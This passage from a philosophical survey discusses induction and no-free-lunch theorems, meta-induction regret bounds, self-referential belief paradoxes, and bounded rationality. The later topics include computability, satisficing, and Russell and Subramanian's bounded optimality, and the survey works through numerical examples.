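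Wolpert and his critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Wolpert says that anyone who uses a learning method must show that the true prior favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is the one claiming that all methods are equivalent, so he must defend the weighting this claim requires. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over all possible learning problems. Their criticism does not affect the weaker claim that nobody can prove by logic alone that one method will do better than another on unseen cases.

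### Weighting methods by their past success

Schurz wants to justify learning from experience without choosing a prior. The problem goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that the past success of induction, or projecting past patterns into the future, is a reason to trust it only if one already trusts induction. Schurz accepts that nobody can prove that induction will succeed. Instead, he recommends what he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction. A forecaster averages the predictions of every method available to her, giving more weight to those that have been more successful in the past.

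Always following the method with the best record so far isn't good enough. Suppose a forecaster does this with two methods, and in every round the one they follow is wrong and the other is right. The forecaster is never right, although each method is right about half the time.

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, sets each method's weight to exp(η × S), where S is the method's total score so far and η controls how quickly the weights shift towards the leaders. Scores run from 0 to 1 a round, and the score of an averaged prediction must be at least the average of the separate scores. With N methods, T rounds and a fixed η, the forecaster's regret relative to the best method has a standard limit:

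Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

To derive it, consider the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. In each round, its logarithm grows by at most η times the forecaster's score plus η²/8. At the end, the sum is at least as large as the best method's own weight, so:

η × best score ≤ ln N + η × forecaster's score + Tη²/8

Dividing by η gives the limit. A small η makes the first term large, because the forecaster is slow to shift towards good methods. A large η makes the second term large, because she overreacts to luck. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives:

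Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 54, so the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. If the best method scores 9,000, the forecaster scores at least about 8,893. The proof assumes nothing about where the events come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them.

The forecaster has to know the number of rounds in advance to choose this η. Schurz's version adjusts η as the rounds go by, and its limit is 1.77 × √(ln N / T) per round, or about 0.027 in this example.

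The forecaster must also be free to predict weighted averages. If she has to say 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, the adversary in Putnam's argument can make her wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right in at least 5,000. She could choose at random in proportion to the weights, but this guarantees low regret only on average, and only if the events don't depend on her random choices. Schurz instead proposes a team of k forecasters who divide their yes-or-no predictions in proportion to the weights. Rounding adds at most 1/(2k) to the team's average regret, which is 0.01 for a team of 50.

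### Why the guarantee doesn't contradict the theorems

Suppose the 10,000 events are tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster and each of her ten methods then score 5,000 on average. If the methods' guesses are unrelated, the luckiest method will typically score about 5,077. The forecaster falls about 77 short of that, which is within the limit of 107. She meets the guarantee without predicting better than chance, because no method in her pool can do so either.

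The guarantee is worth much more when the sequence has a pattern and one of the methods finds it. If that method scores 9,000, she scores at least 3,893 more than someone who stayed with a method that scored 5,000. Such sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and her small losses on the many others balance her large gains on these. Over infinitely many rounds, equal weighting gives zero total probability to the worlds where meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it can beat. Schurz observes that there are still uncountably many such worlds, and argues that nobody should rule them out from the start.

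Wolpert reconciles the results in much the same way. His theorems compare each method's separate average performance, so they don't limit how far one method can beat another on a particular problem. In the table above, copying never falls more than one bit behind always guessing 0, but it can get two bits ahead. A meta-inductive forecaster likewise never falls far behind any method in her pool, but she can get far ahead of it. Wolpert calls this asymmetry a free lunch and regards Schurz's results as an example. He has also speculated that this kind of comparison might eventually justify cross-validation.

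Wolpert and Schurz still disagree, mostly about how much this helps science. Wolpert objects that the guarantee has little bearing on how scientists work, because they consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, whereas Schurz's forecaster adjusts her weights in every round. He also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior on which all frequencies are equally likely, as in the breakfast example, and argues that experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz answers that he has never favoured that prior, and that its supporters mean it to describe a person's degrees of belief, not physical chances.

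Wolpert also imagines a competition between a forecaster who follows the methods with the best records and one who follows those with the worst. For every prior on which the first does well, there is another on which the second does equally well. Schurz agrees, but says that the first forecaster is losing to a method she can't observe. If she could see her rival's predictions, she could add the rival to her pool, and her success rate would approach the rival's whenever the rival was the best available. This is a good defence of his theorem, but the theorem covers only methods in the pool, and a method outside it can beat her by any margin.

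### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Schurz needs a second step to justify ordinary induction. Scientific methods have so far predicted better than rivals such as clairvoyance, so a meta-inductive forecaster should keep relying on them. They may still predict badly, but she has no better option.

Sterkenburg has objected that a guarantee for a fixed, finite pool of methods is too weak, because people keep inventing new ones. Such a guarantee can justify staying with induction for now, but a lasting justification would have to cover a growing pool.

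Schurz responds with a theorem that regret per round still shrinks to zero when the pool of methods grows, provided it grows more slowly than exponentially. The formula above suggests why, since N, the number of methods, appears in it only as a logarithm. Even with 10,000 methods available from the start, the limit on regret over 10,000 rounds is only 0.021 a round. If the number of methods were 2 to the power of the number of rounds, the limit would stay at about 0.59 a round however long the forecaster continued.

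An average over the whole run can still hide a forecaster's poor use of methods that join late. Suppose a perfect method joins the pool for the last 100 of the 10,000 rounds. If the forecaster ignored it completely, she would lose at most 100 points, or 0.01 a round over the whole run, which is less than the original limit of 0.011. To show that she uses new methods well, one would have to count her regret from when each method joins.

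No computable forecaster can include every computable predictor in its pool, for the reason Putnam gave. Schurz accepts this and claims only that meta-induction is the best way to use the methods a person can consult.

### Supplying the assumptions separately

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard learning methods by distinguishing two ways of describing them. A "data-only" method takes data and returns a conclusion, so any assumptions are built in. A "model-dependent" method takes both data and a model that states the user's assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to data-only methods, including a model-dependent method once someone has fixed its model.

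One example is empirical risk minimization. The user supplies a set F of classification rules, and the method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If F is finite and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, then:

Expected error ≤ error of the best rule in F + √(ln|F| / (2n))

Here |F| is the number of rules. The last term is the regret per round above, with rules in place of methods and examples in place of rounds. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples it is about 0.019, so if the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the method's expected error is at most 11.9%.

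The opposite method picks the rule with the most errors on the training data. By the same mathematics, its expected error is within 0.019 of the worst rule's. If the worst rule is wrong 90% of the time, the opposite method is expected to be wrong at least 88.1% of the time. It would be strange to call the two methods equally justified for someone who believes that F contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same argument for cross-validation, where the user supplies a list of learning methods, and for Bayesian learning, where the user supplies a prior.

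This kind of justification is relative to the model. Anyone with reason to think that F contains a good rule also has reason to expect the first method to do well. If F contains no good rule, the method will do badly, but so will any other method that must choose from F.

Wolpert's theorem still applies if every labelling is equally likely. With enough examples, the best and worst rules in F should then both be wrong about 50% of the time. The two methods do equally well because F contains no useful rule.

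Wolpert has a different explanation, that guarantees like this one count errors on all inputs, including those in the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that including the training data often makes almost no difference. If inputs have 40 yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally likely, a learner trained on a million examples will hardly ever see one of them again, and counting those inputs changes its expected error by less than one in a million.

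They also reject the idea that users of learning methods must first show that the world in general is favourable to learning. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accuses Hume of confusing two claims. The first is that every inductive inference needs some assumption. The second, which doesn't follow from the first, is that every inductive inference needs the same assumption, such as "nature is uniform". The two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers, as did the earlier claims about agents and problems.

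A model can contain infinitely many rules and still have a guarantee. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) explains that the model must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "a bowl is tasty if it is hotter than t degrees" can label any single bowl either way. But with two bowls at different temperatures, no such rule can label the cooler one tasty and the hotter one not, so the VC dimension is 1. If the model contains every possible rule on an infinite domain, its VC dimension is infinite and no learner has such a guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that a simpler model has the advantage of stronger guarantees, but that users should not simplify so much that they exclude rules they have reason to think are good.

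The user still needs reasons to believe the model and to think that future cases will resemble the training data. Those reasons usually come from earlier experience, so asking what justifies them leads back to Hume's problem, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept.

They also admit that their distinction works less well for deep neural networks. These networks often have so many adjustable weights that they can represent almost any continuous function, so the model by itself rules out very little. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to find particularly simple ones. So at least some of the assumptions that make a network succeed are built into the training procedure, and the user has never stated them.

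## Beliefs about oneself that defeat coherent reasoning

Learners can fail because something works against them or because they know too little about the world. Even without either problem, a sentence such as "You do not believe this sentence" can make an agent fail.

Suppose Ann reads the sentence and doesn't believe it. Then it is true, and if she knows what she believes, she can see that it is true, so she lacks a belief for which she has conclusive evidence. If she does believe it, then it is false, and she can see that too, so she holds a belief that she has conclusive evidence against. Beth doesn't have this problem, because she can observe what Ann believes and conclude from that whether the sentence, as addressed to Ann, is true.

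Puzzles of this kind are old. Burge (1978), in *Buridan and Epistemic Paradox*, discussed them in connection with the medieval logician Jean Buridan. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, presents the puzzle as a conflict between three principles:

- A rational agent doesn't believe both a claim and its negation.
- If an agent's evidence makes a claim certain, the agent ought to believe it.
- An agent that has made no earlier mistake can always meet all the requirements of rationality.

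Caie's agent, Alpha, always knows whether it believes the sentence, and it understands that the sentence is true exactly if Alpha doesn't believe it. If Alpha doesn't believe the sentence, it breaks the second rule. If Alpha does believe it, the evidence makes it certain that the sentence is false. Alpha then ought to believe that the sentence is false and so, by the first rule, ought not to believe that it is true. Either way, Alpha breaks a rule without having made an earlier mistake, which contradicts the third principle.

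The philosopher Earl Conee suggested in 1987 that the second rule is too strong. Alpha's evidence supports the sentence only as long as Alpha doesn't believe it, and perhaps evidence that would vanish once Alpha believed the sentence creates no duty to believe it. A weaker rule could require an agent to believe a claim only if the claim would still be certain if the agent believed it. Alpha may then leave the sentence unbelieved. The drawback is that Alpha must go on not believing something it can plainly see is true.

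Caie replies with a version that doesn't use the second rule. It uses the claim "Alpha doesn't believe this claim." If Alpha doesn't believe the claim, then by self-knowledge it believes that it doesn't. That is exactly what the claim says, so Alpha does believe the claim. By self-knowledge, Alpha then also believes that it believes the claim, and the two beliefs contradict each other. This version needs a claim that can refer to itself, which some philosophers would reject. It also needs an agent that always has an opinion about its own beliefs. An agent that had never considered whether it believed the claim would avoid the contradiction.

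### A promotion that depends on doubt

The same difficulty arises for credences, or degrees of belief. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Let q be the proposition that she will get the promotion. Alice can't pretend to be less confident than she is, so q is true if and only if her credence in q is below 0.5.

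Let q be the proposition that Alice's credence in q is below 0.5. If Alice knows her own credences, no credence in q fits the probability axioms. If her credence is below 0.5, she is certain that q is true and should give it a credence of 1. If her credence is 0.5 or more, she is certain that q is false and should give it a credence of 0.

Caie argued in 2013 that someone in this position should have whichever credences would be most accurate if she had them. One way to measure inaccuracy is squared error. If a is Alice's credence in q and b is her credence in not-q, her total error is:

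If a < 0.5, so that q is true: (1 − a)² + b²

If a ≥ 0.5, so that q is false: a² + (1 − b)²

The first is always more than 0.25, because a is below 0.5. The second is smallest when a = 0.5 and b = 1, where it is exactly 0.25. These are the best credences Alice can have, but they add up to 1.5, and the axioms require a total of 1. If she obeys the axioms, b = 1 − a, so her error is 2(1 − a)² or 2a². The least she can manage is 0.5, with a credence of 0.5 in each. (Campbell-Moore averages the errors instead of adding them, which halves every figure and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

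| Credence in q | Credence in not-q | Is q true? | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 |

This is surprising because accuracy is usually an argument for obeying the axioms. James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and are more accurate however the world turns out. In a sense, that is true even here. Compared with 0.5 and 1, credences of 0.25 and 0.75 have a smaller error both if q is true (1.125 against 1.25) and if q is false (0.125 against 0.25). But Alice can't get the error of 0.125, because lowering her credence in q to 0.25 would make q true and raise her error from 0.25 to 1.125. Joyce's comparison holds the facts fixed while the credences vary, much as causal decision theory holds the contents of the boxes fixed in Newcomb's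 problem.

Campbell-Moore thinks some strange consequences of Caie's rule are a reason to reject it. If Alice considers q alongside a logically equivalent sentence, such as "q or q", then under the rule she should give q a credence of 0.5 and the equivalent sentence a credence of 0. If credences may be any number, and a proposition is true exactly when the credence in it lies between −0.25 and 0.5, the best credence under the rule is −0.25. One can forbid negative credences, but accuracy alone no longer explains why.

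The rule also conflicts with self-knowledge. Take a proposition that is true if and only if Alice's credence in it is at most 0.5. The most accurate credence is 0.5, which makes the proposition true, so Alice has a credence of only 0.5 in a truth about her own credence. This is a problem for Caie, who also used self-knowledge to argue against the probability axioms, because giving up the axioms doesn't let an agent have both self-knowledge and the greatest accuracy.

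Betting is no better a guide. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Alice is promoted, and she will buy or sell it at a price equal to her credence that she will be. If her credence is 0.5, someone can sell her the ticket for $0.50, and it will pay nothing because she won't be promoted. If her credence is 0.4, someone can buy the ticket from her for $0.40, and she will be promoted and have to pay out $1. Whatever her credence, anyone who knows it can take money from her. Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice shouldn't bet at the odds her credences suggest.

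### Being one's own anti-expert

Evidence about one's own mistakes can also defeat coherent reasoning. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth very well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to go wrong. An anti-expert's beliefs on a subject are evidence that those beliefs are false.

Other people's anti-expertise can be useful. Suppose a device makes people wrong about whether their brains are in a certain state, whichever opinion they form. A neurologist who knows this can learn the state of a connected colleague's brain by asking him and believing the opposite. She can't learn the state of her own brain this way if she is connected to the device, because as soon as she reverses her opinion, the device makes the new one false.

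She can suspend judgment, which leaves her with no opinion for the device to falsify. But a stricter device could put her brain in the state exactly when she doesn't believe it is in that state. If she then suspends judgment, her brain is in the state, and she can work this out. This is the same problem she faces with the sentence "You do not believe this sentence."

In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) reports Egan and Elga's conclusion that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. A simple calculation shows why, at least for someone who obeys the probability axioms and knows her own credences. If her credence in a proposition is 0.8, she leans towards thinking it true, and her credence that she is wrong is 0.2. If her credence is 0.3, she leans towards thinking it false, and her credence that she is wrong is 0.3. Her credence that she is wrong can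 never exceed 0.5, so over 20 yes-or-no questions she can't expect to get more than ten wrong. Egan and Elga prove limits on how far a person can reasonably consider herself mistaken about a subject.

The neurologist therefore can't respond to the evidence about the device as an onlooker would. After watching a thousand trials, an onlooker might be 99% sure that the neurologist's opinion is wrong. The neurologist can't be that sure, whatever she has watched, so she must either become less confident of her opinion or doubt that the device works on her. Moving to a credence of 0.5 seems sensible if the evidence is only that she has made mistakes. But requiring her to disbelieve good evidence because it is about her is less satisfying.

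Bommarito denies that the conclusion holds for real people, and describes cases in which believing oneself an anti-expert makes a person more rational. People don't obey the probability axioms perfectly, and they often don't know what they believe until something prompts them. A manager who thinks that most of her first impressions of job applicants are wrong, for example, may start to check them. Even if she stops believing an impression once she checks it, she may have hundreds of others that she has never examined, and a general belief that most of them are false could be both true and useful. This is a good reason not to apply the limit to people, but it doesn't affect the limit for an agent that is coherent and knows what it believes.

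### Accuracy that a belief brings about

The argument that Alice should have credences of 0.5 and 1 depends on rating beliefs by the accuracy they would produce. Greaves devised several cases that challenge this idea. In the best known, Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play.

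If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1, and each of the other ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is have a credence of 0.5 that each will come out, for an error of 0.25 each and 2.5 in total. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, her error on that proposition is 1. But all ten children will then come out, and she can be certain that they will, so denying what she sees lowers her total error to 1.

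Joyce and Weatherson note that Emily's case is the only one of Greaves's cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses, meaning every view that rates beliefs by their results. Most people would say that Emily should believe there is a child in front of her. If they are right, being epistemically rational doesn't mean making one's beliefs as accurate as possible overall, and Alice has no duty to break the probability axioms for the sake of accuracy.

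Anyone who gives that reply but uses accuracy to justify the axioms must explain why accuracy matters when beliefs don't affect the facts and stops mattering when they do. Campbell-Moore suggests judging possible credences by how accurate they look from the agent's current ones, without supposing that the agent adopts them. This is closer to how people ordinarily weigh evidence, but it leaves Alice without a stable credence. At 0.5 she can see that she won't be promoted, so a credence of 0 looks best. At 0 she can see that she will be promoted, so 1 looks best, and at 1 the best credence looks like 0 again.

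### Credences with no definite value

If no number is stable, perhaps Alice's credence shouldn't be a number. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives some sentences only a range of possible probabilities. In *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, Campbell-Moore applies a related idea to rational credences and finds indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves.

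We can represent Alice's state as a set of two candidate credences in q, 0 and 1, where nothing determines which is hers. If her credence is 0, q is true, so the evidence supports 1. If it is 1, q is false, so the evidence supports 0. Revising both candidates to fit the evidence swaps them, so the set is stable even though neither credence is.

Caie's solution allows that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a rational agent believes a paradoxical claim. This means giving up part of classical logic, such as the principle that Alpha either believes the sentence or doesn't. Many philosophers already do this for "This sentence is not true", and Caie argues only that those philosophers should do the same for beliefs. He admits that his solution may not suit every theory of the mind. If each belief is a separate item in the head, it is hard to see how there could be no fact about whether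 the item is there. An agent that writes its credence down as a number seems unable to avoid having a definite credence.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about a similar case, the "Probabilistic Liar". All these proposals risk a revenge problem, in which someone uses the proposed state to construct a new paradox. Suppose the boss promotes Alice unless she *definitely* has a credence of at least 0.5 that she will be promoted. If her credence is indefinite, or if she has suspended judgment and has none, she will be promoted. She can work this out, so she should be confident that she will be promoted. But then she definitely has a high credence, and she won't be promoted.

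### When every state of belief is irrational

The last option is to give up Caie's third principle and accept that there are epistemic dilemmas, cases where rationality has requirements that nobody can meet together. The philosopher Field describes how a person could appear to face one without any self-referring sentence. Suppose rationality forbids believing contradictions, but a student takes a course from a logician who gives her evidence that rationality sometimes requires believing them. She seems to be bound by the rule against believing contradictions because it is correct, and by a conflicting requirement because of her evidence.

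Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, raises the related worry that even an agent who reasons perfectly might have grounds to be uncertain that she does. Suppose she has just proved a theorem, and a doctor she trusts tells her that she has taken a drug that ruins people's logical reasoning. The probability axioms require her to have a credence of 1 in the theorem, since it is a logical truth, but it would be arrogant of her to ignore the doctor.

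People who accept dilemmas can keep the ordinary rules about consistency and evidence, but "irrational" becomes a weaker criticism, because it no longer implies that the agent could have done better. Accepting dilemmas also complicates the logic of obligation. If Alpha both ought and ought not to believe something, and whatever follows from its obligations is also obligatory, then everything is obligatory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Caie notes that people who accept dilemmas will want to reject or restrict that step. They also need to say what Alice should do. They could tell her to choose the least bad state, but which state is least bad depends on how error is measured. Campbell-Moore constructs a proposition for which the best credences in it and its negation are 0.6 and 0.2 by squared error, but 0.5 and 0 by the plain size of the errors.

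If these dilemmas are real, they support a stronger claim than Skalse's boxes do, because a follower of a rival theory can win on the boxes. If Beth takes Alice's job, the boss responds to Beth's credence instead, so she faces the same dilemma. Every agent that obeys the probability axioms and knows its own credences would then fail on the same problem, whatever its decision theory or prior.

Not every kind of agent fails in Alice's case. A rock has no beliefs about its prospects, so it breaks no rule, and a person who isn't sure of her own credences may have credences that fit the axioms. The failure is also of a different kind. Nobody in Alice's place can get a squared error below 0.25, so an agent with credences of 0.5 and 1 meets the success standard even though it breaks the axioms.

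## Rationality with limited computation

The agents in these paradoxes can work out everything that follows from what they know, but real agents can't, because calculation takes time and memory. There are also some questions that no program can answer, however long it runs.

### Questions about programs

Suppose someone offers an agent $1 for correctly saying whether a program will ever finish. The agent sees the whole program and answers "yes" or "no". Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows every relevant mathematical fact, so a perfectly rational agent would always win the dollar.

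In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program finishes. For any program A that answers such questions, we can write a program D that asks A whether D itself will finish. D loops forever if A answers "yes" and stops if A answers "no", so either answer is wrong. If A never answers, D never finishes, and A misses the dollar it could have won by saying "no".

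It is hard to call this problem unfair, because although the builder wrote D with A in mind, the offer pays anyone who gives the right answer, for whatever reason. Even an agent that always gives the same answer would beat A here if that answer were right. Each question has only two possible answers, so some agent gets it right, and for any finite list of questions there is a program that stores the correct answers. Turing's proof rules out only a single program that answers every such question correctly.

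People already care about some of these questions. A short program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it found one that wasn't the sum of two prime numbers. It would run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Under the standard theory, an agent should bet on whichever answer is correct, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which answer that is.

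### Ideals that agents can approach

A standard that no agent meets can still be useful if real agents can get closer to it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, asks only that an ideal agent's choices be limit computable, like the predictions of Levin's mixture. This means that some program's guesses about them eventually settle on the right answer. Someone can stop the program at any time and use its current guess, which will be good if the program has run long enough, but there may be no way to know how long that is.

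Perfect play in the dollar game meets this standard. A program can run D, or any other program, and guess "no" until the program it is running finishes, then switch to "yes". The guess changes at most once and always ends up correct, but while it is "no", nobody can be sure that it won't change.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, fails the standard because of ties. Suppose going left and going right are both worth exactly ½, and a program keeps improving its estimates of the two values. If it always guesses that the action with the higher estimate is best, its guess might switch forever, because the estimates may never establish that the values are equal. Leike shows that versions of AIXI that only need to be nearly optimal avoid this problem. For example, a program could change its guess only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than 0.01, and its guesses would then settle.

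Limit computability seems a reasonable minimum for an ideal, but it gives little guidance on how to act before a deadline. A program that guesses at random for a billion years before it starts to improve meets the standard as fully as one that guesses well from the start.

### Finite tasks that take too long

Many problems that a program can solve in principle are still impractical to solve. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considers how long it would take to use a truth table to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The table has a row for every combination of truth and falsehood among the propositions, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Each independent proposition doubles the number of rows, so N propositions need 2ᴺ rows.

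Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. It runs for 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. If a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, the calculation is:

Time per row: 10⁻¹⁵ ÷ (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds

Time available: 20 billion years ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds

Rows checked: (6.3 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (3.3 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹

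The computer can just finish a table for 137 propositions, which has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows, but it gets little more than halfway through a table for 138, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Using the current estimate of the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, would lower the limit by only one proposition.

Truth tables are a crude way to check beliefs for consistency, and other methods can check many large sets quickly. But no known method is quick for every set. Whether one exists is an example of a more general question, whether every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly (the class NP) is also one it can solve quickly (the class P). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the view that P is smaller than NP as a famous unproved conjecture. So Cherniak's arithmetic rules out truth tables for this purpose, but not every other method.

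Cherniak (1983) had already argued that philosophers should study minimal rationality instead of ideal rationality. Such a theory sets a lower limit on how well an agent must reason, and it can allow for inferences that are easy for one kind of creature but too hard for another. *The Universality of Logic* defends the opposing view that every rational creature has certain logical abilities. For instance, perhaps a creature that could never infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet" wouldn't really believe that it is cold and wet. But someone could accept this and still agree with Cherniak about the 138 propositions.

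Limited computation also makes it hard to satisfy coherence, which seemed the least demanding standard of rationality. Suppose Ann wonders whether 8,051 is a prime number. She sees that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 40% of numbers of that size that pass this test are prime, so her credence that 8,051 is prime is 40%. She then notices that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and her credence falls to 0. Under the probability axioms, as philosophers usually apply them to mathematics, it should have been 0 all along.

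The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that, like Ann's, change as a calculation proceeds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates can't be expected to obey the usual laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. It notes that some formal theories of limited reasoners nevertheless require an agent to assign ordinary probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Ann's 40% was sensible given the work she had done, and a standard under which it is irrational doesn't help her decide how to use her next minute.

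### When to stop thinking

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that an agent with limited time should look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. He called this satisficing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes a satisficing agent as one that sets an aspiration level in advance and deliberates until it finds a solution that meets it.

Suppose Beth is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, and waiting for each one costs her $2,000. If she accepts the first offer of at least $80,000, she will wait for five offers on average and get an average price of $90,000, or $80,000 after the cost of waiting. A minimum of $50,000 would leave her with $71,000 on average, and a minimum of $95,000 with only $57,500. The best minimum is $80,000 because the next offer has a 20% chance of beating it, by $10,000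 on average, so waiting for that offer would gain her $2,000 on average, exactly what it costs.

So satisficing can be the best policy, but only if the aspiration level is right. To calculate that level, Beth had to know how likely each offer was. Russell and Subramanian point out that researchers could calculate the best level for some problems, but that Simon's approach didn't lead to a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

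In 1971, Good suggested a more general standard, which he called type II rationality. It means maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and effort that deliberation requires. Type I rationality, the classical kind, ignores that time and effort.

Suppose that after thinking for t seconds, an agent can make a choice worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)), and that each second of thought costs 2. The net value is:

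100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − 2t

| Seconds of thought | Value of the choice | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3 | 10 | 29.3 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 20 | 43.2 |
| 16 | 79.8 | 32 | 47.8 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 60 | 35.0 |
| 60 | 99.8 | 120 | −20.2 |

After t seconds, further thinking improves the choice at a rate of 10e^(−t/10) per second. This rate falls to 2, the value lost for each second spent thinking, when t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds. The agent should then stop, with a net value of about 48. An agent that thinks for a minute makes an almost perfect choice but ends with a net value of about −20.

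Finding the answer of 16 seconds also takes thought. Suppose the agent needs five seconds to work it out, and each second still reduces the value by 2. Its net value falls to about 38, less than the 43 it would get by always thinking for ten seconds without planning. Planning is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.3 seconds. The agent could try to work out whether planning will be that quick, but that also takes time, and so does deciding whether to try.

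Good's example was chess. A program chooses a move by examining possible continuations, and a type II rational program would examine whichever ones led it to the best move before its time ran out. But identifying those continuations can be harder than choosing the move. Good proposed a fairly simple procedure for deciding what to examine, but as Russell and Subramanian say, it is far from optimal. They argue that such a procedure can't be justified if each decision is judged separately, because some other sequence of calculations would have been better for that decision.

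The regress is less serious if one calculation can guide many decisions. Suppose a designer takes a minute to find the 16-second rule, and that minute is worth 120. The rule gains about 4.6 more per decision than always thinking for ten seconds, so the total gain exceeds 120 by the 27th decision. The agent using the rule doesn't need to know why it works.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian therefore apply the standard of rationality to programs instead of to individual decisions. They begin by defining the perfectly rational agent for comparison. Let **E** be a class of environments, each with a probability, and let V be the average utility an agent gets in them. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all possible agent functions:

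f* = argmax V(f, **E**), over every function f from observations to actions

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program available on a particular machine M:

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over every program l that M can run

Here "argmax" means whichever f or l makes V largest. The utility depends on what happens in the environment, including while the agent is still thinking. A chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long scores badly under tournament rules because it loses on time.

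A machine with limited memory always has a best program, because it can hold only finitely many different programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million. It can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Each program has an average score at tournament chess, and at least one has the highest score.

This is consistent with Turing's proof and with Skalse's boxes, since the best program can still fail on a problem designed to defeat it. It remains the best program for the class unless that problem has enough weight to lower its average below another program's. Without the memory limit, there might be no best program, because there might be an endless series of longer programs, each slightly better than the last.

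Bounded optimality also depends on the choice of class. If **E** contains only the question of whether D finishes, a program that just prints the correct word is bounded optimal, even though it doesn't reason. Bounded optimality can therefore be a sensible standard for an agent only if the class resembles the situations the agent will face.

A best program exists, but it may be impossible to find. The number of possible programs in the chess example has about 20 million digits, while the number of rows that Cherniak's computer could check has only 42. The best program may also be impossible to understand. Russell and Subramanian mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who concluded that the best procedure for choosing a philosophy department's PhD students might be neither elegant nor illuminating. The agent has escaped the regress, but the designer generally hasn't, because they still have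 to decide how long to search for a better program.

Judging programs instead of actions can also change which behaviour counts as rational. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the last round, neither has any reason to cooperate, so both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. But the economist Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be stable if the players are simple programs with limited memory. A player with too little memory to count the rounds accurately can't plan to defect in the last one, so this limit leaves both players better off.

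### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that sorts letters by zip code to show that people can sometimes design bounded-optimal agents. The machine photographs each letter and uses neural networks to try to read the code. Slower networks are more accurate, but the machine must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If it has no reading by then, it puts the letter in a reject bin.

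If the machine has the same fixed time for every letter, it should run the most accurate network that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers the result's value by a fixed amount c, it should run the network with the highest q − ct, where q is the network's quality and t its running time. This is the same calculation as in the stopping problem, but the designer makes it once.

When letters arrive at unpredictable times, it can be better to run several networks in turn and use the best result available when the next letter arrives. Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and has a quality of 0.5, a slow one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.9, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. An unread letter is worth nothing.

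Quick network only: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Slow network only: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Quick, then slow: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61

The last line is higher because the quick network's result is available while the slow one runs. There is a 50% chance that the next letter arrives during those five seconds and a 40% chance that it arrives after both networks have finished.

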